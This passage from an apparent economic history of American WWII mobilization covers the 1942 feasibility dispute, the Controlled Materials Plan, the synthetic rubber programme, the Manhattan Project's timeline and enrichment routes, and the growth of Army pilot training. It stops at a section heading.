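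The dispute was sharpest over the programmes for 1943. On 6 October 1942 Nathan told the War Production Board that they added up to $115 billion and were impossible. His committee worried as much about balance as about size. Factories were ahead of schedule on items that were easy to make and behind on the hard ones, and an army could not use one without the other. Impossible goals also led companies to build factories they would not need. The committee wanted a single body to weigh strategy, economics and politics together and decide what the country should make. Since August, May had been showing the board how far deliveries fell short of the schedules set at the start of each month. In November he reported that the gap was widening and blamed the services' buying officers.

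General Brehon Somervell, the head of Army supply, wanted the War Production Board to reject the economists' findings and keep them out of sight. He thought the estimates were too uncertain to justify cutting military programmes, and he did not want economists and politicians sharing control of strategy. He had his own interest in the outcome, because earlier in 1942 he had tried to put the board under the military chiefs. The historian Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, *Keep from All Thoughtful Men*, takes its title from Somervell's memorandum.

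Somervell had a reasonable point about uncertainty. The estimate for 1942 turned out to be about 10 per cent too low, and high goals did encourage companies to try harder. But the services' total of $60 billion was more than a third too high. Planners could work with an error of 10 per cent, whereas the larger error meant that some contracts would fail and nobody could predict which.

The Hoover Institution's book review, *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, says that the board accepted the economists' findings over Somervell's objections. Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the programme. In November they cut about $13 billion from the 1943 goals, leaving about $80 billion. These figures seem to cover less than Nathan's $115 billion did, so the cut was smaller than the difference between $115 billion and $80 billion suggests.

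### The date of the invasion of France

American generals had hoped to land in France in 1943. Lacey argues that the economists' figures ended that hope by showing that the United States could not equip a large enough army before 1944. He says George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, already knew this when he met the British at Casablanca in January 1943. His account contradicts the usual story that the British talked the Americans out of an early invasion.

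Other work partly supports him. The economist Michael Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the feasibility dispute as the prelude to a key decision on the size of the forces. Hacker also concludes that the time needed to mobilize industry largely dictated Allied strategy. The Victory Program's target date, the spring of 1944, is consistent with this conclusion.

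The Army's official histories of strategy give more weight to an earlier decision. In July 1942, more than two months before Nathan's report to the board, Roosevelt and Churchill chose to invade North Africa that autumn. The American and British military chiefs recorded at the time that this would probably rule out a landing in France in 1943. The Allies also needed to defeat the German submarines and build more landing craft, and the British still opposed an early landing.

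Lacey is more convincing about why the Americans could not reverse the July decision than about why they made it. With unlimited production, they might have equipped the troops in North Africa and still built up an invasion force in Britain for 1943. The economists showed that the Americans could not do both. It is much harder to show that the landing would have gone ahead in 1943 if the production figures had been better.

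### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The cuts reduced the total, but officials still had to decide how to divide the metal among factories. In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been running the joint Army and Navy Munitions Board. Six weeks later, on 2 November, Eberstadt announced the Controlled Materials Plan. He drew on the British system for sharing out steel, a scheme proposed by car engineers, and the services' wish to receive a fixed share of each metal and divide it themselves.

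The plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium by the quarter:

1. Each manufacturer listed the metal in one tank, gun or ship, including the parts its subcontractors made.
2. The agency buying the weapon, such as the Army or the Maritime Commission, used these lists to work out how much metal its whole programme needed, and sent its claim to the War Production Board.
3. A committee of the board compared all the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment of each metal.
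4. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
5. Each contractor kept what it needed for its own purchases and passed the rest to its subcontractors, who did the same.
6. The mills filled orders that carried an allotment number and reported their shipments to the board.

Companies that sold common items to many customers got their allotments directly from the board. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

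An allotment number worked like a ration ticket. It gave its holder a stated quantity of metal in a stated quarter, and priority ratings no longer decided who got the metal. In the example of the steel mill, the board might give 400 tons to escort ships, 300 to tanks and 300 to trucks. The officers buying trucks would know at the start of the quarter that they could build only half the trucks they had planned, and could halve their orders for tyres and engines. Nearly every weapon needed one of the three metals, so Eberstadt relied on the limits on metal to also limit orders for labour, parts and other materials.

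The figures for the last quarter of 1943, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff took from the board's reports, show how it worked in practice:

| Metal | Claimed | Expected supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million tons) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
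| Brass and other copper alloys (million pounds) | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

Claims for copper exceeded supply by 31 per cent and claims for carbon steel by 27 per cent, partly because agencies expected their requests to be cut and asked for more than they needed. The board allocated somewhat more of every metal except aluminium than it expected the mills to produce, possibly to keep pressure on them.

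The plan took effect in part on 1 April 1943 and in full on 1 July, eight months after Eberstadt announced it. The board had to train officials and businessmen across the country, and Eberstadt's papers on the plan deal almost entirely with finding staff. People who understood the control of materials were scarce, and few of them wanted to move to Washington. By the time the plan took effect, Nelson had dismissed Eberstadt in a struggle over who should run the board. The number of agencies claiming metal doubled from seven in the original outline to fourteen in the summer of 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943).

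The plan did not cover finished parts. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves, motors or turbines, and by early 1943 shortages of such parts were delaying several programmes more than shortages of metal. The board therefore began to approve production schedules for the scarcest parts, and sometimes moved orders from overloaded factories to ones with spare capacity.

### Whether the plan raised output

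Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the success of the whole mobilization. The best-known claim comes from the journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." He pointed out that munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this claim against monthly figures, which contradict it. Munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They also looked for the months in which the growth of each type of munitions changed pace. Growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Ammunition was the only type whose growth sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan began. After allowing for falling unemployment,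 they found no reliable effect of the plan on any type of munitions.

They also argue that metal was no longer very scarce by then. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel allotted to them, which they probably would not have done if contractors had been desperate for it. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then fell because orders fell. The aircraft makers' shortage of aluminium eased at about this time, but aluminium output was still rising then, so the extra supply may explain the easing just as well as rationing does.

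Some allotments may also have gone unused because the plan was working. It made each company justify its orders, which may have removed padded claims. There are also small signs that materials were used better. Shipyards' steel stocks fell to their lowest level relative to use in August 1943, and output per worker in the yards rose by about 12 per cent between July and its peak later that year. But both changes had begun earlier, and long production runs probably explain most of the rise in output per worker.

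Total output does not show whether the right programmes got the metal. The plan's main purpose was to get steel to escort ships or landing craft when they needed it, and it could have done that without raising the total. It probably helped with this, though nobody has measured how much. It almost certainly did not cause the rise in output, which came mainly from plants that companies had begun building well before Eberstadt took office.

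Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush. The government offered good prices and paid for factories, companies rushed in, and output rose when the factories were ready. The comparison fits aluminium well, since output tripled between 1941 and 1943 once the government had taken on most of the risk of new plants. It fits 1942 less well, because the same rush produced $60 billion of orders for a $40 billion economy, and officials had to cut them back.

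### Synthetic rubber

Metal ran short because demand grew too fast, but rubber ran short because most of the supply disappeared. More than 90 per cent of American crude rubber imports had come from areas that Japan cut off at the start of the war, mainly from plantations in south-east Asia. New plantations could not replace this supply quickly because a rubber tree takes several years to yield, and officials could not count on wild rubber from South America.

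Chemists already knew how to make substitutes. Buna-S, the most useful for tyres, combines butadiene, a gas made from petroleum or alcohol, with a liquid called styrene. German chemists had developed it by the early 1930s, and the Soviet Union had long used its own methods. In the United States, DuPont had been selling neoprene since the 1930s, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had invented butyl rubber. But substitutes cost far more than plantation rubber, so companies produced only small amounts. The United States made 8,383 tons in 1941, while essential wartime uses alone would need more than 500,000 tons a year.

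After Pearl Harbor the government set out to build plants able to make 800,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Members of Congress from farm states wanted the butadiene made from grain, and accused business interests of blocking this. In July 1942 Congress passed a bill to create an independent rubber agency whose needs would come before all others. Roosevelt vetoed it on 6 August because it would have broken up the War Production Board's control of materials, and appointed a committee to examine the whole problem. Its members were Bernard Baruch, who had run war production in 1918, and the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, James Conant and Karl Compton.

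The committee reported on 10 September, five weeks later. It found that a dispute between two agencies had delayed butadiene plants. It also found that the War Production Board's rubber staff had needed six weeks to get data on the manufacturing processes from another part of the government. Nobody had taken up a Soviet offer to share technical information, and none of the agencies running the $600 million programme had a recognized group of experts to decide technical questions. The committee advised the government to put one person in charge, raise the programme's capacity to 1.1 million tons, and push the existing programme through rather than start again with new designs.

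Nelson gave the job to William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad. Jeffers pressed so hard that he came into conflict with other programmes. Rubber plants needed the same valves, pumps and heat exchangers as escort ships and plants for high-octane aircraft fuel, so giving him everything would have meant fewer escort ships. Time's *Struggle for Power* reported that he had to settle for 43.6 per cent of what he wanted.

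Output was as follows:

| Year | Synthetic rubber (long tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,383 |
| 1942 | 22,434 |
| 1943 | 231,722 |
| 1944 | 753,111 |

In the summer of 1942 officials had expected about 516,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943, more than twice what the plants delivered. The shortfall shows that a single manager with the president's backing could not get the plants finished on schedule. It does not show that Jeffers failed, since he did not control the supply of parts and output still rose tenfold in a year. On average the plants made about 19,000 tons a month in 1943 and 63,000 in 1944. Essential uses needed about 47,000 a month, so output probably passed that level around the end of 1943, two years after Pearl Harbor. The programme reached this rate so soon partly because engineers were scaling up established chemical processes.

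### Stockpiles and rationing

For those two years the country relied mainly on rubber it already had. The government had started buying a reserve in 1940, while ships could still bring rubber from Asia. On 1 July 1942 the country had 578,000 tons in stock, and officials expected another 53,000 tons of imports by January 1944. They estimated military and other essential needs for the same eighteen months at 842,000 tons, leaving 211,000 tons for the synthetic plants to supply.

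At that rate of use, the stock and imports would have run out in the middle of August 1943. The plants made 231,722 tons during 1943, a little more than the gap. If needs had matched the forecast, the country would have ended the year with less than a month's supply left, even counting the synthetic rubber made in 1942. The Baruch committee had warned that a delay of about four months would leave too little for both the armed forces and essential civilian driving.

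The forecast of 842,000 tons allowed nothing for ordinary car tyres, which was possible only because the government had stopped most private drivers from buying new ones. Tyre rationing began in January 1942, less than a month after Pearl Harbor, with local boards issuing permits to doctors and other essential users. The rubber on the country's nearly 30 million cars then became a second reserve, which the government stretched by making people drive less and more slowly. That autumn it set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, since tyres wear out much faster at high speed. The Baruch committee called petrol rationing "the only way of saving rubber," and in December the government began rationing petrol nationwide. Petrol was short along the Atlantic coast, where submarines were sinking the tankers that brought it, but it was plentiful in much of the country.

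These measures took weeks or months to start because they needed clerks, forms and public cooperation. The plants needed valves and steel, and took about two years to reach the required rate. The measures could not have replaced the plants, because an army in the field uses up tyres whatever civilians do. Without the reserve bought before Pearl Harbor, the country would have run out of rubber for trucks and aircraft long before the plants were ready, however little people drove.

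## The Manhattan Project

The engineers who built the rubber plants were scaling up established chemistry. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to make an atomic bomb, had to build factories for processes that had barely worked in a laboratory. People who propose an "AI Manhattan Project" usually use the name as shorthand for speed. The original project had the president's support and nearly unlimited money, but it also had to wait for answers from physics and chemistry.

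| Date | Stage | Months from the warning letter |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to warn Roosevelt | 0 |
| July 1941 | A British report on the bomb reaches Washington | 23 |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt orders a full study of whether a bomb is possible | 26 |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge | 37 |
| December 1942 | First chain reaction, and approval of full-scale plants | 40 |
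| February 1944 | First enriched uranium from the Tennessee plants | 54 |
| February 1945 | First plutonium from the Hanford reactors reaches the bomb laboratory | 66 |
| July 1945 | Test in New Mexico | 71 |

Gosling (2010) argues in *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by the Department of Energy, that no single decision created the project. The lead time was therefore 45 months counted from October 1941, when Roosevelt ordered a study, or 31 months counted from his approval of the plants. An average new aircraft plant also took 31 months from the start of construction to full operation.

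### The warning letter and two years of small-scale research

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. The reaction can run slowly as a source of heat or quickly enough to explode. American physicists heard the news in January 1939.

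According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realized what needed to be done. A small group of foreign-born physicists did most of the early lobbying. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, helped Einstein draft the letter of 2 August 1939. Roosevelt did not learn its contents until 11 October, after Germany had invaded Poland. He then set up a Uranium Committee, which met on 21 October and asked for four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000.

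Officials caused some of the delay. The Department of Energy's *Early Government Support* describes convincing them as "slow going", and the Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014) finds no "sense of urgency" in the Uranium Committee. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940. In June 1940 the science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium work. For security reasons Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which excluded the people who had pushed hardest for the research.

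The science was also unsettled. Enrico Fermi, who led the chain-reaction experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. In March 1940 physicists showed that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up one atom in 140 of natural uranium. But a bomb needs fast neutrons, and nobody had enough uranium-235 to test whether they would work. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewing the programme still discussed a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons and did not expect one before 1945.

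A British calculation changed Bush's mind. Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists in Britain, had worked out how much uranium-235 would explode with fast neutrons. The MAUD Committee, set up by the British government in the spring of 1940, built on their work and estimated that ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. A draft of the committee's report reached Bush in mid-July 1941, a few days after a second group of American reviewers had said they could promise no immediate use.

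On 9 October 1941 Bush reported to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible but to come back for permission before starting production. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* treats this as the provisional go-ahead. On 19 January 1942 Roosevelt returned a further report from Bush with a handwritten "OK".

For these years, Gosling relies heavily on *The New World*, the official history that Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published in 1962. President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* advises readers to treat it as a "first draft" because, according to Hewlett, Atomic Energy Commission officials could change the text. The dates are probably reliable, but the judgments about whose caution caused delays are less certain, since the commission had inherited the project and its reputation.

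### From approval to construction

By the spring of 1942 the project had plenty of money and too little time, much as George Marshall had said of the Army in July 1940. It still could not start building its plants because nobody knew which process to use. The scientists in charge could not tell which of four methods was best, so on 23 May they recommended preparing all of them for full production.

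The Army's Corps of Engineers took over construction that summer and gave the job to Colonel James Marshall. He put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army put Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to get the site and obtained a higher priority rating. The scientists had wanted to move faster since May, so a more impatient manager could probably have saved some of the four months before Groves took over.

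Groves also hurried the scientists. On 5 October he gave the University of Chicago laboratory a week to agree on the design of a plutonium-producing reactor, and said that even wrong decisions were better than none. He asked DuPont to build the plants. DuPont warned that nobody knew whether a chain reaction would work. It said that at best it could make plutonium in quantity by 1945, and thought even that unlikely.

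On 1 December Groves told DuPont to start design and construction anyway. The next afternoon, in a racket court under a Chicago stadium, Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The reactor contained 400 tons of graphite, 50 tons of uranium oxide and six tons of uranium metal, and ran at half a watt. On 28 December Roosevelt approved about $500 million for full-scale plants.

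### Four routes to bomb material

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, an artificial element. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the much more common uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight.

- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms bend more sharply and land in a different collector.
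- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes. Slightly more of the lighter molecules get through, and the plant repeats the step thousands of times.
- Thermal diffusion puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one around it. The lighter molecules gather near the hot wall and rise to the top.
- A reactor, which scientists then called a pile, turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium. Chemists can then extract the plutonium, although intense radiation means that they have to do it by remote control.

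Another method, the centrifuge, spun the gas so fast that the heavier molecules moved outwards. The project dropped it in November 1942 because vibration kept breaking the test machines. Thermal diffusion was then a small Navy project outside the programme. The other three methods went ahead at the same time.

| Route | Plant | Construction | First useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | Y-12, Tennessee | From February 1943 | February 1944 |
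| Gaseous diffusion | K-25, Tennessee | From mid-1943 | Early 1945 |
| Thermal diffusion | S-50, Tennessee | 1944 | Winter of 1944–45 |
| Reactors | Hanford, Washington State | From August 1943 | February 1945 |

Funding several routes at once saves time because no route has to wait for another to fail. Three two-year attempts take six years one after another but two years side by side. Funding several routes also improves the odds of success. If three routes each had an independent, even chance of working by 1945, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. In practice the routes were not independent, since they competed for the same skilled workers and equipment, so the true figure would have been lower.

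The experts kept changing their rankings of the methods, which was another reason not to choose just one. The MAUD report dismissed every method except gaseous diffusion. In the autumn of 1942 the American committee considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley. Within weeks a review panel under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, put gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. If Groves had built only the diffusion plant, he would have had no uranium bomb in the summer of 1945, because a bomb needed much purer uranium than the plant could then produce. According to the Department of Energy, the plant was enriching uranium to nearly 7 per cent in June and reached 23 per cent only when the whole plant began running in August.

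The uranium enrichment methods finally worked when they were combined. In the winter of 1944–45 Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy in Tennessee, arranged for partly enriched uranium from the two diffusion plants to go to the electromagnetic plant for finishing. The project had funded the processes as rivals, with no initial plan to combine them.

### The diffusion barrier

The gaseous diffusion plant needed a barrier that would let the lighter molecules of uranium hexafluoride through and withstand the gas, which attacks most materials. The Nuclear Museum's *John Arnold's Interview*, with an engineer who worked on the problem, describes how hard it was to find one. Each square inch needed millions of holes too small to see with an ordinary microscope.

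The process needs so many steps because each one enriches the uranium only slightly. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. The lighter molecule moves about 1.0043 times as fast (the square root of 352/349), so even a perfect barrier would raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by only 0.43 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 1,280, which takes at least 1,700 steps. Historical Marker Project's *K-25 the gaseous diffusion plant* gives about 3,000 for nearly pure uranium-235 in practice. A fault in the barrier therefore affected the whole plant.

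Researchers at Columbia University took up gaseous diffusion in 1940. By the end of 1941 they had shown in a single-step test that it could work, according to *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, a chapter of Smyth's report. In November 1942 they still had no enriched sample, and engineers doubted that anyone could make enough nickel barrier before the war ended. Work on K-25's power station began in June 1943 and on its main building in September, although the barrier did not yet exist.

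Late in the summer of 1943, Groves cut K-25's planned enrichment to about 50 per cent. Early in 1944 he ordered a crash programme to make the barrier, and by the middle of the year even the British, who had promoted gaseous diffusion, advised relying on Lawrence's method instead. The barrier problem was solved after the builders switched from a flat barrier to tubes. In the Nuclear Museum's *Percival Keith's Interview*, Keith, who headed the engineering company, recalled that change as essential to finishing the job. K-25 began operating early in 1945, more than four years after the Columbia work started.

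Once the design worked, the new plant could use it at scale because the building was already there. This is the best argument for starting construction before the research was finished. But the crash programme began only after a year in which the project approved a half-billion-dollar plant, assuming somebody would solve the barrier problem. More chemists working on the barrier in early 1943 might have saved some months, at little cost compared with the building.

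### How fast uranium accumulated

Even a working process had to run long enough to produce a bomb's worth of material. In 1940 physicists calculated that a single laboratory machine would need 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. By the end of 1942, Lawrence's plans for the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, assumed that 2,000 separating units could produce 100 grams a day. Each unit would then separate one gram every 20 days, about half a million times the rate calculated in 1940.

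Even so, 100 grams a day is slow, and the first approved plant had only 500 tanks. If each tank held one unit, the plant would have made 25 grams a day. One possible target is the MAUD estimate of ten kilograms. In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that the bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates. Tripling the MAUD figure gives 30 kilograms.

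| Plant | Uranium-235 a day | Days to make 10 kg | Days to make 30 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tanks | 25 grams | 400 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 tanks | 50 grams | 200 | 600 |
| 2,000 tanks | 100 grams | 100 | 300 |

Groves wanted all 500 tanks delivered by the end of 1943. If they had all started on 1 January 1944 and run perfectly, they would have made ten kilograms by early February 1945 but would not have reached 30 kilograms until April 1947. Planners hoped to fit several units into a tank, which would have shortened these times. However, a bomb needs more than the minimum amount that can sustain an explosion, which would have lengthened them. This simplified example explains why Groves responded to Oppenheimer's warning by doubling the electromagnetic plant.

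The plant also ran far below its planned rate at first. The project had skipped the pilot plant, the small trial version manufacturers normally build to find faults. Between October and December 1943 the first group of tanks leaked, was pulled out of line by the magnets, and short-circuited because of rust and dirt in the cooling oil. Groves shut the group down on 15 December. A second group started in January and by the end of February had produced about 200 grams of uranium that was 12 per cent uranium-235, or roughly 24 grams of the useful kind. At the planned rate it would have made about 200 grams of uranium-235. The first four groups did not run together until April, four months late.

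The trial reactor in Tennessee took about nine months from groundbreaking to its first chain reaction. Skipping a pilot plant for Y-12 may therefore have saved a few months overall, despite the breakdowns.

Richer feed made the greatest difference. A group of tanks handles a roughly fixed weight of uranium a day, and natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235. If the feed is 7 per cent uranium-235, the same tanks handle ten times as much uranium-235 a day.

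The thermal diffusion plant supplied some of this richer feed and could have done so sooner. Officials had passed over the method in 1940, and Bush and his deputy did so again in 1942. The Navy kept working on it, but Roosevelt had told the Army to run the bomb programme without the Navy, and Groves did not have current information on the work until Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944. Groves then ordered a plant of 2,142 columns in 90 days, more than twenty times the size of the Navy's plant. It ran on steam from the K-25 power station, which was nearly finished. The need for that steam limits how much time Groves could have gained, but he could have prepared the columns while the station was still being built.

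In August 1944 Groves promised Marshall one uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. Los Alamos fixed the bomb's design in February 1945. The designers were confident enough to skip a test, so for the next five months the schedule depended mainly on how fast the plants in Tennessee could deliver uranium.

### The reactor shutdown at Hanford

DuPont's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in the desert of Washington State, took less time to build than the separation plants had taken to work properly. In the summer of 1943, shortages of workers and drawings forced DuPont to stop work on the buildings for extracting plutonium. Builders broke ground for the first reactor's water plant on 27 August 1943 and started on the reactor itself in February 1944. Fermi loaded the reactor's first uranium on 13 September 1944.

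It started on 27 September and ran for about three hours at more power than any reactor had reached before. Then the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped. The next morning it started again by itself, rose to the previous level and fell once more.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium splits. It absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can end the chain reaction. Once the reactor stops, the xenon decays and the reaction can resume. Fermi's first reactor had been far too weak to show the effect, and nobody could have observed it before running a powerful reactor, however much money they spent.

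DuPont's engineers had built extra tubes for uranium into the reactor, although some scientists thought them an unnecessary precaution. Filling these tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. It discharged its first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day 1944, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945. Gosling does not separate the time lost to xenon from the time the uranium would have spent in the reactor anyway, so we can say only that the delay was less than three months. Without the extra tubes, DuPont would have had to alter or rebuild the reactor. The company could not have predicted xenon poisoning, but it had designed the reactor with room for unexpected problems.

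### The plutonium gun that would not work

Los Alamos first planned to use the same gun design for plutonium and uranium. The gun would fire one piece of the metal into another. Each piece was too small to explode alone, but together they would be large enough for a chain reaction. If a stray neutron started the reaction before the pieces met, the metal would melt and blow apart with little force.

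Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously, and more of it forms the longer the uranium stays in the reactor. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had identified plutonium in February 1941, had warned about this. Los Alamos could measure the problem only after the trial reactor in Tennessee, which started in November 1943, had made enough plutonium for samples. The measurements showed that no practical gun could bring the pieces of plutonium together fast enough. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944.

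The alternative was implosion, in which explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides until it explodes. This needs an almost perfectly even shock wave, which nobody knew how to make. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion as a low-priority project, but interest grew after the mathematician John von Neumann argued in late 1943 that faster compression would need less plutonium. After July 1944, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around the problem. Groves and Conant sent scientists from Chicago and Tennessee, hired civilian machinists, and brought in enlisted soldiers with technical training.

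The implosion bomb was tested on 16 July 1945, a day short of a year after the laboratory abandoned the gun design for plutonium. Money and priority helped with staff and equipment, but the experiments still had to be done in sequence. The project could not learn that the gun would fail until it had plutonium from a reactor. Neddermeyer's small team had already been working on implosion for little money, so the laboratory did not have to start from nothing in 1944. If it had given implosion as much attention as the gun from the start, the plutonium bomb might have been ready some months sooner, though Hanford did not deliver plutonium in quantity until May 1945.

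### Cost, workforce and competition for materials

The project cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. In November 1941 an American committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million, and at the end of 1942 Roosevelt approved $500 million. Spending reached $100 million a month by the middle of 1944. K-25 cost $512 million, nearly a quarter of the total.

The Manhattan Project cost about a twentieth of the $45 billion spent on aircraft, and less than the roughly $3 billion the Ordnance Department spent on ammunition plants. The country could afford it without cutting the main weapons programmes much, which is one reason Groves could fund several methods at once.

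Historians usually put the peak workforce at about 125,000 to 130,000 in the middle of 1944, most of them construction workers. That was roughly as many people as one of the five largest aircraft makers employed. Hanford had a population of 50,000 in the summer of 1944. Planners first expected about 13,000 people at Oak Ridge, the new town in Tennessee, but it had 75,000 by September 1945.

The project had more trouble finding the right people and parts than finding enough of them overall. Y-12 was short of electronic tubes, generators and workers skilled enough to meet its specifications. A high priority rating could not increase the number of trained machinists. Los Alamos was short of physicists, many of whom were already working on radar. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind Y-12's magnets. The bomb also depended on the B-29,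 the only new American bomber the Army was preparing to carry it.

Because the project was secret, Groves, unlike the officials in the rubber programme, rarely had to argue in public about where to build or which company to hire. But secrecy also slowed the buying of supplies at Los Alamos, and it probably helped keep the Navy's thermal diffusion work hidden.

### Would an earlier start have brought an earlier bomb?

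Fear of a German bomb drove the schedule. Jones (1985) writes in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, that Los Alamos opened in early 1943 during "what was believed to be a desperate race with Germany". The Germans were little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, but Americans had little reliable information about this until late in 1944, so their urgency was reasonable.

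The claim that the United States wasted two years has some support. The Americans had been in contact with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, and could have done similar calculations themselves that year. Money for materials was also short. In November 1939 the Uranium Committee requested 50 tons of uranium oxide, which was as much as Fermi's reactor eventually held, and four tons of graphite, which was a hundredth of what the reactor needed. Shortages of both materials were still delaying Fermi in the autumn of 1942. A few million dollars spent on purer graphite and uranium in 1940 might have brought the first reactor forward by a year, and the later steps on the plutonium route all depended on having a reactor.

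Forecasts from the time suggest that the start date was not the only limit.

| Date | Source | When a bomb might be ready |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | National Academy committee | Not before 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD report | In about two years |
| March 1942 | Bush | 1944, if everything went quickly |
| December 1942 | Bush | First half of 1945 |
| August 1944 | Groves | By 1 August 1945 |

The first American estimate was the most accurate, although the committee that made it knew the least about how a bomb would work and gave only an earliest date. The MAUD estimate was wrong by two years. The MAUD Committee had calculated the physics well but had never built plants like these. Most of the later estimates put the date further off as engineers learned what the plants needed.

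More money could not have sped up other discoveries much either. Seaborg identified plutonium only in February 1941 and isolated a sample he could weigh in August 1942. Work on the diffusion barrier took four years, even as its staff grew. An earlier project would also have competed with ammunition plants for builders and scarce machine tools, and with DuPont's explosives work for engineers. By the time the actual project needed large numbers of people, the main phase of ammunition plant construction was over.

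The stages after approval would probably have taken about as long whenever they started, since tanks, reactors and bomb designs needed testing, and uranium accumulated at a fixed rate. Each month by which approval came earlier would therefore have finished them almost a month sooner, as long as the science was ready. The science was ready for a uranium programme by late 1940 or early 1941, roughly a year before Roosevelt's approval in January 1942. If the government had committed to one at that point, it might have had a uranium bomb in the second half of 1944 and a plutonium bomb a little later. This estimate is rough because no one can know how the shortages of 1941 would have affected such a project.

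The research would have been the cheapest part of that year. In December 1941 the project gave Lawrence $400,000 for his separation work, one five-thousandth of the programme's final cost. Roosevelt could have paid for that work and for Fermi's graphite in 1940 without committing to a bomb, and he would have known a year earlier which plants to build.

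## Training factory workers and aircrew

The Manhattan Project could hire tens of thousands of construction workers but ran short of machinists and physicists. Other war programmes had the same problem, because training people for difficult jobs takes much longer than hiring them. The best record of how long training took comes from the Army's flying schools, which ran fixed-length courses and counted their students and graduates throughout the war.

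### From 500 pilots a year to 81,000

In 1938 the Army was training about 500 pilots a year, according to Time. When Germany invaded Poland, it had about 2,000 pilots and 2,600 aircraft mechanics, according to *The Definition of Policies*, a chapter in the official history of the Army's air arm. Output over the next five years appears in *Personnel, Training and Crews*, part of the Army Air Forces' own statistical record:

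| Year | Pilots who finished advanced training |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,786 |
| 1941 | 7,244 |
| 1942 | 24,948 |
| 1943 | 61,872 |
| 1944 | 81,024 |

Pilot graduations peaked in the spring of 1944 at 28,963 in three months, 16 times as many as in all of 1940. Aircraft production peaked that March, so the schools and the factories took about the same time to reach full output.

The Army set three targets in nine months, each well above the last. The quarterly figures show when the schools first reached each rate:

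| Target (pilots a year) | Date set | First quarter at that rate | Months from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | May 1940 | July–September 1941 | 14–16 |
| 12,000 | July 1940 | January–March 1942 | 18–20 |
| 30,000 | February 1941 | October–December 1942 | 20–22 |

Most of the time needed to reach the third target went to building airfields and putting students through their course. According to *The Foundations of a War Training Program*, another chapter of the official history, Congress paid for twenty more flying schools in April 1941, and all of them were open by June 1942. A class that started that June could finish in December.

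### How far the Army could shorten the course

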